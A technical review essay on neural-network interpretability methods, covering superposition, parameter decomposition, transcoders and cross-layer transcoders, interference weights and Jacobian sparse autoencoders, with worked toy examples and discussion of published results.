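A Bloom filter is a data structure that answers this kind of question using little memory. Each item corresponds to a few positions in a list, and adding the item marks those positions. An item counts as present if all its positions are marked. Suppose A has positions 1, 4 and 7, and B has 2, 4 and 9. Adding both marks 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. An item with positions 1, 2 and 9 would then be a false positive, because it counts as present but was never added. An item that was added always counts as present.

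Gibson's network gives each token a small set of neurons. The input weights fall into two distinct groups of values that show which neurons are in each set, and the output weights have exactly the same pattern. The hidden layer approximately marks every neuron that belongs to at least one of the active tokens. When the network made a mistake, it wrongly included a token whose neurons were all marked. In one example, tokens with all but one of their neurons marked received a little probability.

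The errors are therefore rare but large, unlike the small, constant interference in the fourth-power network. Overlap between the active tokens even helps here, because it leaves fewer neurons marked and so fewer chances of a false positive. Gibson's explanation is also incomplete, since it doesn't account for how close the network comes to giving the active tokens equal probability.

Gibson had earlier designed the error-free circuits in *Ping pong computation in superposition* by hand. The Bloom filter network is better evidence about training because gradient descent found its code.

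### What is left of APD's and SPD's results?

APD and SPD decomposed the original network's weights, and their decompositions may still describe those weights correctly. For example, SPD found 100 subcomponents in the input weights, and that result does not depend on why the network beat the naive solution.

The problem is the ground truth. Braun and colleagues inferred a list of 100 mechanisms from the task, but the neurons were also fitting the 9,900 off-diagonal entries of M. The scores could not have shown this because they measure only how each input affects its own output, and the network's advantage came from mixing between different inputs.

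The results are therefore not evidence that either method can decompose computation in superposition. A commenter on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* raised this objection soon after its release, noting that SPD seemed designed for a case its test network didn't contain. Tests on this network also couldn't show whether mechanisms still add up to the weights when training produces the superposition.

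The fourth-power network allows a better test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim planned to test APD and SPD, but those tests do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. They also trained a version whose inputs first pass through a random 1,000-dimensional embedding, and found the same codewords. That version would be the harder test, because a method would have to find the feature directions as well as the neurons each feature uses.

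## Do transcoders learn the mechanism of the network they replace?

APD and SPD split up a network's own weights, so their components have to add up to those weights. Transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), have weights of their own, and training compares them with the original layer only through inputs and outputs. In its simplest form, a transcoder computes

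ŷ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b)

Each feature reads one direction of the input, a row of W_enc, and writes one direction to the output, a column of W_dec called its decoder vector. Training reduces the squared error between ŷ and the real output y, plus a penalty on active features. The error is small whenever ŷ is close to y on the training data, however the layer computes y. If two computations give the same outputs on this data, the penalty favours the one with fewer active features, even if the layer performs the other.

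Olah gives a reason to expect the transcoders' mechanisms to differ only to a limited extent from the network's. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same list in different ways, but if their memory also matches after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Transcoders trained on every layer must likewise match the network after every layer, and each has only one nonlinear step to do it. Olah's test showed that a transcoder can still learn a different mechanism within that one step.

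### A memorised data point

The test uses the absolute-value network, in which each output is ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ), so the true mechanism has two features per dimension, one for positive inputs and one for negative. Olah calls the note "very preliminary".

In the basic version, each input is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned the expected features almost exactly. Olah used a tanh sparsity penalty, which levels off as an activation grows and so approximates the number of active features. With the more common L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the activation, the transcoder learned duplicate features.

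Olah then mixed in many copies of one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a new feature of the form

p · ReLU(s p·x − b)

where s and b are learned numbers. Suppose s = 1 and b = 2. On the repeated point, p·x is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes p, which is the correct output. On other inputs it is active only if the first three values add up to more than 2, which is rare in sparse data.

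The true mechanism needs three active features on this point: ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃). The new feature replaces all three, so two fewer features are active. If the point makes up 5% of the data, as it did in one of Olah's runs, this lowers the average number of active features per input by 0.1. More generally, if the point makes up a fraction r of the data and each active feature adds λ to the loss, memorising it lowers the loss by about 2λr. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether such features form.

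The saving requires the three ordinary features to be inactive on p, and Olah found that their reading directions had rotated to make them inactive there. For example, the first feature could read x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ instead of x₁. That is zero on p and still correct when only x₁ is active. But if x₁ is 0.8, x₂ is 0.4 and x₃ is 0, the feature's activation is 0.6 instead of 0.8. Memorising one point can also distort the features that describe the real mechanism.

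To detect memorisation automatically, Olah used an admittedly crude score. It is the component of a feature's output on p along the direction of p, minus the most the feature writes to any one of the three dimensions. The memorising feature above writes (1, 1, 1), which lies along p and has length 1.73, so its score is 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. An ordinary feature writes (1, 0, 0), which has a component of 0.58 along p. Subtracting 1 gives a negative number, which counts as zero.

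A feature that responds to a single data point is a mistake here, because the absolute-value function has no special case for p. Such a feature can be correct in other networks, since networks do memorise some of their training data.

### Matching the Jacobian

As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing Jacobians, the matrices that describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs at a given point. At the repeated point, raising x₁ slightly raises the true y₁ by the same amount and leaves y₂ and y₃ unchanged, but in the memorising transcoder it raises all three. The same pattern holds for x₂ and x₃, so for the first three dimensions the true Jacobian is the identity matrix, while the transcoder's is filled with ones. The two differ in the six off-diagonal entries.

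In a layer of ReLU neurons, the Jacobian plausibly reflects the mechanism because it is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights. Reordering the neurons changes neither the Jacobian nor what the layer does. The same is true of doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights.

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

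‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example this is 6. Calculating it directly would be extremely expensive in a layer with thousands of inputs and outputs. The cheaper method multiplies both matrices by the same random vector v and compares the results:

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

Suppose each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the example, the quarter of vectors whose three entries all have the same sign give 12, and the rest give 4. The average is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, the same as the full calculation. Training can therefore use a new random vector at each step, and the estimate will be right on average.

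Adding this term removed the memorising feature in Olah's test. The features for the three repeated dimensions were still slightly rotated, so the recovered mechanism was close but not identical to the true one.

A transcoder can also largely avoid an L1 penalty by using features that are barely active but have a large effect on the Jacobian. Such features have large weights and a very negative bias. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) is only 0.01 when x is 1, but its slope is 100. With an output weight of 0.01, it adds 0.0001 to the output and 1 to the Jacobian. Olah found that the tanh penalty helped significantly, and suggested also penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

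A perfect match may not even be desirable. If a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, those neurons also serve other features. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value, for the feature itself, and nine small ones for the other things the neurons help represent. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would be copying interference. The aim is then to match the Jacobian better than ordinary transcoders do, without an obvious point at which to stop. (Jacobian sparse autoencoders also use this matrix in training, but to make the connections between features sparse.)

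### How well do transcoders match real layers?

Researchers can calculate the Jacobian of a language model's layer without knowing the layer's mechanisms, so they can use this check on language models as well as toy networks. The usual score is the cosine similarity between the flattened Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues tested transcoders on an 18-layer language model. The similarity appeared to fall as the transcoders grew larger, though they described their results as preliminary.

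They point out that each active feature contributes a rank-one matrix to a transcoder's Jacobian, so the Jacobian's rank cannot exceed the number of active features. The real layer's Jacobian can have a much higher rank. Their alternative switches whole matrices on and off instead of single directions, and it matched the real Jacobians substantially better than transcoders did with the same number of active units. It also addresses a problem they had seen when studying addition, where transcoders used separate features for individual cases such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers geometrically and add them through simple transformations, which separate features for each case would not capture.

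Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, traced the partial match between a transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's to features that nearly copy single neurons, reading and writing in almost the same directions. In a late layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The near-copies alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

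Because of the limit on rank, the score of 0.3 is weaker evidence against the transcoder than it seems. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the layer's most active neurons alone, and these matched or exceeded the transcoder only in late layers. The 0.05 is stronger evidence, since it suggests that most of what the transcoder adds to the neurons does not describe how the layer responds to its inputs. In a related test, a replacement built from the most active neurons, with a small learned correction, gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately, so reconstruction error is a poor guide here too. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they tested only small changes to the input, and some non-neuron features might still prove faithful under larger ones.

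A third test comes closer to a ground truth in a language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Its neurons are mostly easy to interpret, and each MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of the contributions of eight known neurons. Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving each the same number of features and the same limit of eight active at a time.

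| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised output error | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Average similarity to the neurons' output directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |

For comparison, 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24 on cosine similarity. The transcoder scored 0.709, so it recovered a good deal of the real structure, and it beat the sparse autoencoder in every variant tested. But a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so its features were on average far from the true ones, even though it reproduced the outputs with an error of only 1% and could have represented the layer exactly.

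Korznikov and colleagues argue that a transcoder, unlike a sparse autoencoder, can't learn convenient but unfaithful features because it has to reproduce the layer's behaviour. Their comparison supports a weaker claim, that this requirement helps. Olah's memorising feature met the requirement on the training data but was still unfaithful.

### Transcoders that write to several layers

In an ordinary, or per-layer, transcoder, every feature belongs to one layer. Language models often have similar features in many consecutive layers, so a description built from per-layer transcoders contains long chains of near duplicates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened these chains with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of layer ℓ's output is

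ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^(ℓ′)

where the sum runs over layer ℓ and all the earlier layers ℓ′, and a^(ℓ′) are the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ′.

Attribution graphs built from transcoders trace how active features affect each other and the output on a particular prompt. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph included a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph merged into features in the first layer.

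A cross-layer transcoder still has to match the output of every layer, but it can produce a late layer's output directly from an early layer's input. This relaxes the constraint that made Olah's sorting analogy reassuring. When Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders on the same prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this exchange. They wrote that if the exchange takes place in the real model, the cross-layer description is unfaithful.

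They also altered features and compared how the original model and its replacement responded. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Such tests show that the replacement differs from the model, but finding which steps it gets wrong requires already knowing the model's steps.

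### A circuit with two steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and colleagues, provides such a case. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
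- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which reads their outputs:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 because a is true and b is false. In the same way, h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are both ReLU(−3) = 0. The second layer computes ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the answer is true. If c changes to 1, it equals d, so h drops to 0 and the second layer computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

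| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine values have their own dimensions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, giving the cross-layer version 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly.

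The cross-layer transcoder used eight features in the first layer and none in the second, and the eight work as a lookup table from the inputs to every output. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and they write both the intermediate values and the final answer. Each of the other four detects that one of the XORs is false, sets the matching intermediate values to zero, and lowers the final answer, which cancels any contribution from the first group when the answer should be false. One feature is active when the expression is true, and two or three are active otherwise.

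In the per-layer version, the second transcoder can use only what the second layer receives. It read only the four dimensions that hold e, f, g and h, and was active only when the expression was true, so it had found the second step.

The network itself depends on that step. Removing the second-layer neuron leaves nothing to write the final answer, and cutting the connection between the two layers also breaks the computation. In the cross-layer description, however, the second layer doesn't need the first layer's results. Lange and colleagues propose cutting connections between layers as a test for language models. The cut should do little harm if the layers merely strengthen the same feature, but the behaviour should fail if a later layer transforms an earlier layer's result into something new.

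### Why the shortcut is cheap

Skipping the second layer can reduce the number of active features. A lookup table could have one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one XOR is true, and none for the other four, where every neuron is at zero. It would average 12/16 = 0.75 active features per input. A per-layer transcoder could use the same table in the first layer, but it would also need a second-layer feature for the four inputs on which both XORs are true, which raises the average to 1.

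| Description | Average active features per input |
|---|---|
| The network's own five neurons | 1.25 |
| Lookup table with a second-layer feature | 1 |
| Lookup table in the first layer only | 0.75 |
| The trained cross-layer transcoder | about 2 |

In the last row, the trained transcoder had more active features than the real mechanism, so finding the sparsest solution does not explain why it skipped a step. The researchers also chose the sparsity setting. The toy result shows that training can produce a shortcut, but the argument that the loss encourages shortcuts depends mainly on how much the extra connections add to the loss.

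Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty for one feature is

λ tanh(c × ‖W_dec‖ × a)

Here a is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and ‖W_dec‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Joining two vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √2 ≈ 1.41, not 2. With N layers, the length grows as √N, while the total penalty for using a separate feature in each layer grows as N. The tanh function further reduces the penalty for extra connections, because it is almost flat for features that are already strongly active. The table shows the penalty for c = 2, with λ and every activation and decoder length set to 1.

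| How the output reaches the layers | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature writes to one layer | 0.964 |
| One feature writes to two layers | 0.993 |
| Two features write to one layer each | 1.928 |

Writing to a second layer adds 0.029 to the penalty, and activating a new feature adds 0.964. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of the most active features, the extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

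One objection is that a shallow computation usually needs many more neurons than the deep one it replaces, so the penalty should be lower for learning the true steps. Lange and colleagues accept this in general, but note that the penalty depends on how many features are active at once, so a large lookup table incurs little penalty if only a few of its entries are active on any input. They also acknowledge that a lookup table is unusually easy with 16 inputs and may not be feasible for a language model, which has a far larger range of inputs.

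They think the most promising remedy is to measure each layer's decoder vector separately and add the lengths, so that writing to two layers counts as 2 instead of 1.41. A commenter who had tried something like this on transcoders for the language model Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers. The tanh function may explain this, because in the example above the change would raise the penalty for writing to two layers only from 0.993 to 0.999, still far below the penalty for using two features.

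### GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Lange and colleagues then looked for signs of the same shortcut in language models. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active at a time. To make the comparison fair, they trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, summing the loss over all layers. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, the number of active features was similar across layers.

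For Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, they used existing transcoders to build attribution graphs for 60 prompts. A third of the prompts were memorised texts such as software licences, a third were written for the purpose, and a third were random sentences from the internet. For each graph, they took the connections that raised the score of the most likely next token and calculated what share of the total came from features up to a given layer. With per-layer transcoders, this share rose roughly linearly with depth, while with the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total came from the first two layers.

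We would expect both results if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but also if they work as intended. When a feature persists through ten layers, a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to represent it once, in the earliest layer, which also shifts activity and influence to earlier layers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a persisting feature can look identical to a shortcut. In the Gemma comparison, the two transcoders also came from different groups, so other differences in training could have contributed to the result.

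Their most detailed example is the text of the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts the word "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of features appeared to combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word, such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them.

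The verb features also responded to text outside the licence. They were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers applied them with a moderate negative strength, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on an invented licence also shifted the model's predictions towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

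The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer transcoder. Its graph connected the output mostly to features in the first two layers, and these features represented particular tokens or were always active. Someone using this graph would conclude that Gemma had simply memorised the sentence. The per-layer graph suggests that Gemma applies its general knowledge of grammar as usual and adds a small memorised correction. The two accounts could lead to different predictions about how Gemma would continue a slightly altered licence.

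The interventions are good evidence that the verb directions affect Gemma's output and that the cross-layer transcoder left out something useful. They don't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. Lange and colleagues admit that nobody knows the true circuit. The model may use a shallow lookup, in which case the cross-layer transcoder would be correct and the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Olah's memorising feature shows that per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. A licence that appears word for word in many documents is the kind of repeated data that produces such features.

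Shabalin and Piotrowski later found another possible problem in two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they measured how much of its decoder wrote to later layers and how closely the feature matched a single neuron in its own layer. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The evidence is indirect, because a feature that several layers do compute together might not resemble a single neuron either.

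### Does the route matter if the outputs agree?

When Lange and colleagues first published the work, one commenter asked them to show that the toy transcoder gives wrong answers on unusual inputs, such as values other than 1 and −1. The commenter thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions outside the training data. One of the researchers agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but argued that matching behavior is not enough to make it faithful. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and comparing their answers would never reveal the difference.

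The toy network provides a neat example of this. Suppose a cross-layer transcoder keeps e, f, g and h as first-layer features and adds four more:

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one feature for each combination of signs. The sum of these four features equals i for every input between −1 and 1, including all the fractional values. For example, with a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 0.9 and d = −0.9, the original has e = 0.5 and g = 0.8, so i = 0.3. The shortcut gives 1.5 + 1.8 − 3 = 0.3 as well. This transcoder would pass the commenter's test throughout that range even though it skips the second step.

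The shortcut would fail on more extreme inputs. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network has e = 2 and i = 1, while the shortcut gives zero. The trained transcoder has different features, so it might fail on less extreme inputs or in other ways.

A second commenter pointed out that a single layer can compute this function, and asked whether it matters if the transcoder doesn't show the original circuit. The reply was that a cross-layer transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that it does. The same commenter thought the licence example might be a single missed feature. The researchers answered that their account of the loss predicted such omissions, and that they were working on more cases.

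Whether the route matters depends partly on how the description will be used. The shortcut predicts the toy network's answers to ordinary inputs as well as the true mechanism does, but it is worse at predicting the effects of interventions. If someone sets e to zero between the two layers, the original's answer changes from true to false on the first input in the table above, while the shortcut predicts no change. Researchers who use transcoders to decide which part of a language model to edit or monitor need to predict the effects of interventions. Parameter decomposition ties its components to the original weights to make such predictions more reliable, and Bushnaq and colleagues have compared it with transcoders on a language model.

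## Do methods that seek sparse connections find the true ones?

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders limit the number of active features but not the number of connections between them. With 32 active features before a layer and 32 after it, a single input has 1,024 possible connections. If most of them matter, a list of the features explains little. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares this to reading a Python function, which is manageable with 5 arguments but nearly impossible to reason about with 32,000.

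Several methods therefore look for a description in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Such a description can be accurate only if the network's computation has few connections, which isn't true of every network. Superposition also creates accidental connections, which a method has to distinguish from the useful ones.

### How overlap creates connections

Suppose a network represents feature A as the direction (1, 0) and feature B as (0.6, 0.8). In the next layer, neuron A′ should respond to A, and its weights point in A's direction. Neuron B′ should respond to B, and its weights point in B's direction. Neuron C′, with weights (0.3, −0.225), makes some use of A but none of B. The strength of each connection is the dot product of the feature's direction and the neuron's weights. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the network doesn't store it as a single number.

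| | To A′ | To B′ | To C′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| From B | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The weight of 0.6 from A to B′ exists only because the two directions overlap. If B′ has a bias of −0.6 and A is never above 1, A can't activate B′ by itself, so the connection usually has no effect. When A and B are both 1, the connection raises the activation of B′ from the correct 0.4 to 1. Yet this weight is twice as large as the useful one from A to C′, so someone who kept only the largest connections would keep it and lose the useful one.

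Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such accidental connections interference weights. They study the toy model of superposition as a set of small circuits that each copy one feature to its own output. The virtual weights are then the entries of WᵀW. For the pentagon with columns of length 1, five of the 25 entries equal 1 and copy the features. The other 20 are interference weights, ten equal to 0.309 and ten equal to −0.809.

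### Telling useful weights from interference

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of an interference weight. One compares the network's weights with the ideal weights it would have if it didn't have to compress them. The other counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it doesn't make the loss worse.

Their first network had 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time. They trained it twice from different random starting points and compared the virtual weights. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not agree. Comparing two networks can therefore help separate the two kinds of weight, but for a language model this would require training a second model and matching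 its features to those of the first.

In a language model, useful and accidental weights had seemed to overlap in size, which made them look harder to separate. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a random matrix with mostly zero entries and v is a constant. The two kinds of weight now overlapped strongly in size. Finding suitable settings took some searching, and none of them kept all the properties they wanted when the network was trained to convergence. They describe the whole note as very preliminary.

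If the overlap is typical, researchers cannot read a network's circuits off its virtual weights, even with a perfect list of features. Testing each weight by removing it would take too much compute for a large model, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried indicators that take less compute, such as a weight's average contribution to its target. These looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total effect on the loss they captured than by how many useful weights they found.

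Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on a prediction makes it worse.

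Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. How much a weight changed the model's predictions, for better or worse, was a better guide than its size to whether it could be removed. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.3. Removing the smallest weights did far more damage.

The result was still far from sparse. In a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, but that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original network. Preserving 99% would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million. They suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser description.

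### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik and colleagues look for such features by making sparse connections part of the training objective. They train two sparse autoencoders together, one on an MLP layer's input x and one on its output y. Each keeps only the k strongest features for each token, with k = 32 in the main experiments.

Together with the layer, the two autoencoders define a function from input features to output features. It rebuilds x from the input features, runs the layer, and reads off the output features. The entry Jᵢⱼ of this function's Jacobian is the rate at which output feature i changes as input feature j increases. The training loss adds a penalty on these entries to the two reconstruction errors:

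L = error(x) + error(y) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Suppose two input features are active and the layer doubles each of them. If the output features have the same directions as the input features, the Jacobian has two entries of 2 and two of 0, which add up to 4. If the output features are rotated by 45 degrees, all four entries have an absolute value of 1.41, and these add up to 5.66. Both pairs of output features reconstruct y perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the pair with fewer connections, so the method prefers that pair.

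With 32,000 features in each autoencoder, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. Only the 32 × 32 entries between active features can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of these autoencoders on a small model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

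They tested the method on three open Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. At a well-chosen λ, the Jacobian had far fewer large entries than with ordinary autoencoders, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. The features scored about the same on automated tests of how understandable they were. In one strongly connected pair, both features were active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't".

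A Jacobian describes only small changes, so a connection with a slope near zero could still matter when an input feature changes a lot. To check this, Farnik and colleagues lowered input features by 1, which is large compared with their median activation of 2.5. The slope predicted the size of the effect almost exactly for 97.7% of feature pairs. In most of the exceptions, the change switched off a feature that was close to a threshold.

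### Trained and randomised transformers

As a control, Farnik and colleagues ran the method again on the same transformers with random weights. The trained networks had much sparser Jacobians than the random ones, and the penalty reduced the number of large entries more in the trained networks. The researchers infer that the method detects structure that training creates.

This test could show that training leaves some structure for the method to find. Unlike a test on a network with a known mechanism, it can't show whether the method reports the right connections, because nobody has a list of the right ones for Pythia.

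The result may also partly reflect scale, because the main measure counts the Jacobian entries above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, two of the entries 0.05, 0.02 and 0.008 count. If the layer's output shrinks to 40% of its size, the entries become 0.02, 0.008 and 0.0032, and only one counts, although the pattern of connections is the same. Farnik and colleagues checked that their penalty mostly concentrates the Jacobian in fewer entries instead of shrinking all of them. But that check compared the two kinds of autoencoder, so it doesn't rule out a difference in scale between trained and random networks.

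Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) later tested the method on a toy language model, but without a ground truth. In *SCALAR*, they trained a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters on Shakespeare. They ranked the connections between two autoencoders by importance, removed them step by step, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The resulting score is lower when fewer connections are enough to preserve the predictions.

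Jacobian sparse autoencoders scored 8.5% better than ordinary ones overall. They scored 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers, but worse in the first and last. The first layer's result was extremely poor in percentage terms, probably because of bad tuning, but its scores were too small to affect the total much. The method also failed to train effectively across a whole transformer block, which includes attention. No test of the method on a network with known mechanisms seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

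### Does the method make the right computation sparse?

One objection to Jacobian sparse autoencoders is that they make the autoencoders' computation sparse without changing the network's. The objection is right that training changes only the autoencoders. In the doubling example, the layer's Jacobian has two or four nonzero entries depending on the choice of output features, but the layer itself is the same.

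The method isn't meant to alter the network, though. Any description of a layer requires a choice of features, and finding features that reveal a simple structure can be a real discovery. But training rewards the autoencoders for sparse connections, so finding sparse connections afterwards is weak evidence that the network uses the autoencoders' features. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian doesn't by itself imply a sparse computation.

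In *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, Drori (2025) tried removing connections completely instead of penalising their slopes. During training, the method learns which virtual weights to set to zero, so two features are either always or never connected. On Pythia-70m, many features never became active, and the results were too ambiguous to say whether the approach works. Drori also saw feature splitting, which adds connections. If "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" are separate features, a later feature that depends on animals needs a connection to each of them.

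### The Local Interaction Basis

An older method was tested on a network with a known algorithm. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so that the right rotation would reveal them. Their method finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, drops those with almost no variation, and rescales the rest to vary equally. Working back from the output, it then uses Jacobians to find the directions that most affect the next layer, and drops any directions that have no effect. The researchers hoped that features along the remaining directions would have few connections.

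Their main test was on transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, which usually learn the Clock algorithm. Such a network represents the numbers as points on several circles. Each circle has a frequency, which is how many times the points go round it as the numbers run from 0 to 112. A good feature should mostly involve a single frequency, at least in the early layers. The researchers compared their method with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only how much the activations vary.

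The new method was better than PCA at excluding directions that later layers don't use. In the middle layer, PCA included about 14 irrelevant features across five networks, and the new method included 3. The new method had no clear advantage at separating frequencies. The table shows how many of the ten most important features in each layer had over 90% of their variance explained by a single frequency.

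| Network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

The whole difference comes from network 4. Without it, PCA leads by 63 to 61.

The researchers also counted how many connections they had to keep for 99.9% accuracy. The new method needed fewer connections in the attention layer of all five networks, but in the MLP layer of only three. They then searched for groups of features that mainly connected to each other, hoping for one group per frequency. This worked fairly well in one network, which they describe as cherry-picked, but not reliably in the others.

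Results were better on small image classifiers, where the method always needed fewer connections than PCA and found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. On the language models GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, the method's features were no easier to understand than PCA's, and the connections between them remained fairly dense. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form was not applicable to large language models, as the modular-addition results had already partly suggested.

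### A circuit that uses every neuron

These methods all assume that sparse connections exist, but Newgas trained a network that mostly lacks them. It receives 100 inputs, of which three are 1 and the rest are 0, and must compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. In the main experiment, it has 1,000 neurons followed by a linear readout for each pair.

Each neuron's input weights take only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Every neuron therefore reads every input. To compute the AND of inputs 1 and 2, the readout in effect sorts the neurons into four groups by the signs of their weights for those two inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and all the other inputs at zero, the groups have these activations:

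| Group (signs of weights for inputs 1 and 2) | Neither input is 1 | Only input 1 is 1 | Only input 2 is 1 | Both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (+, +) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 (+, −) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (−, +) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C (−, −) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. For another pair, the same neurons form different groups, so every neuron contributes to every output.

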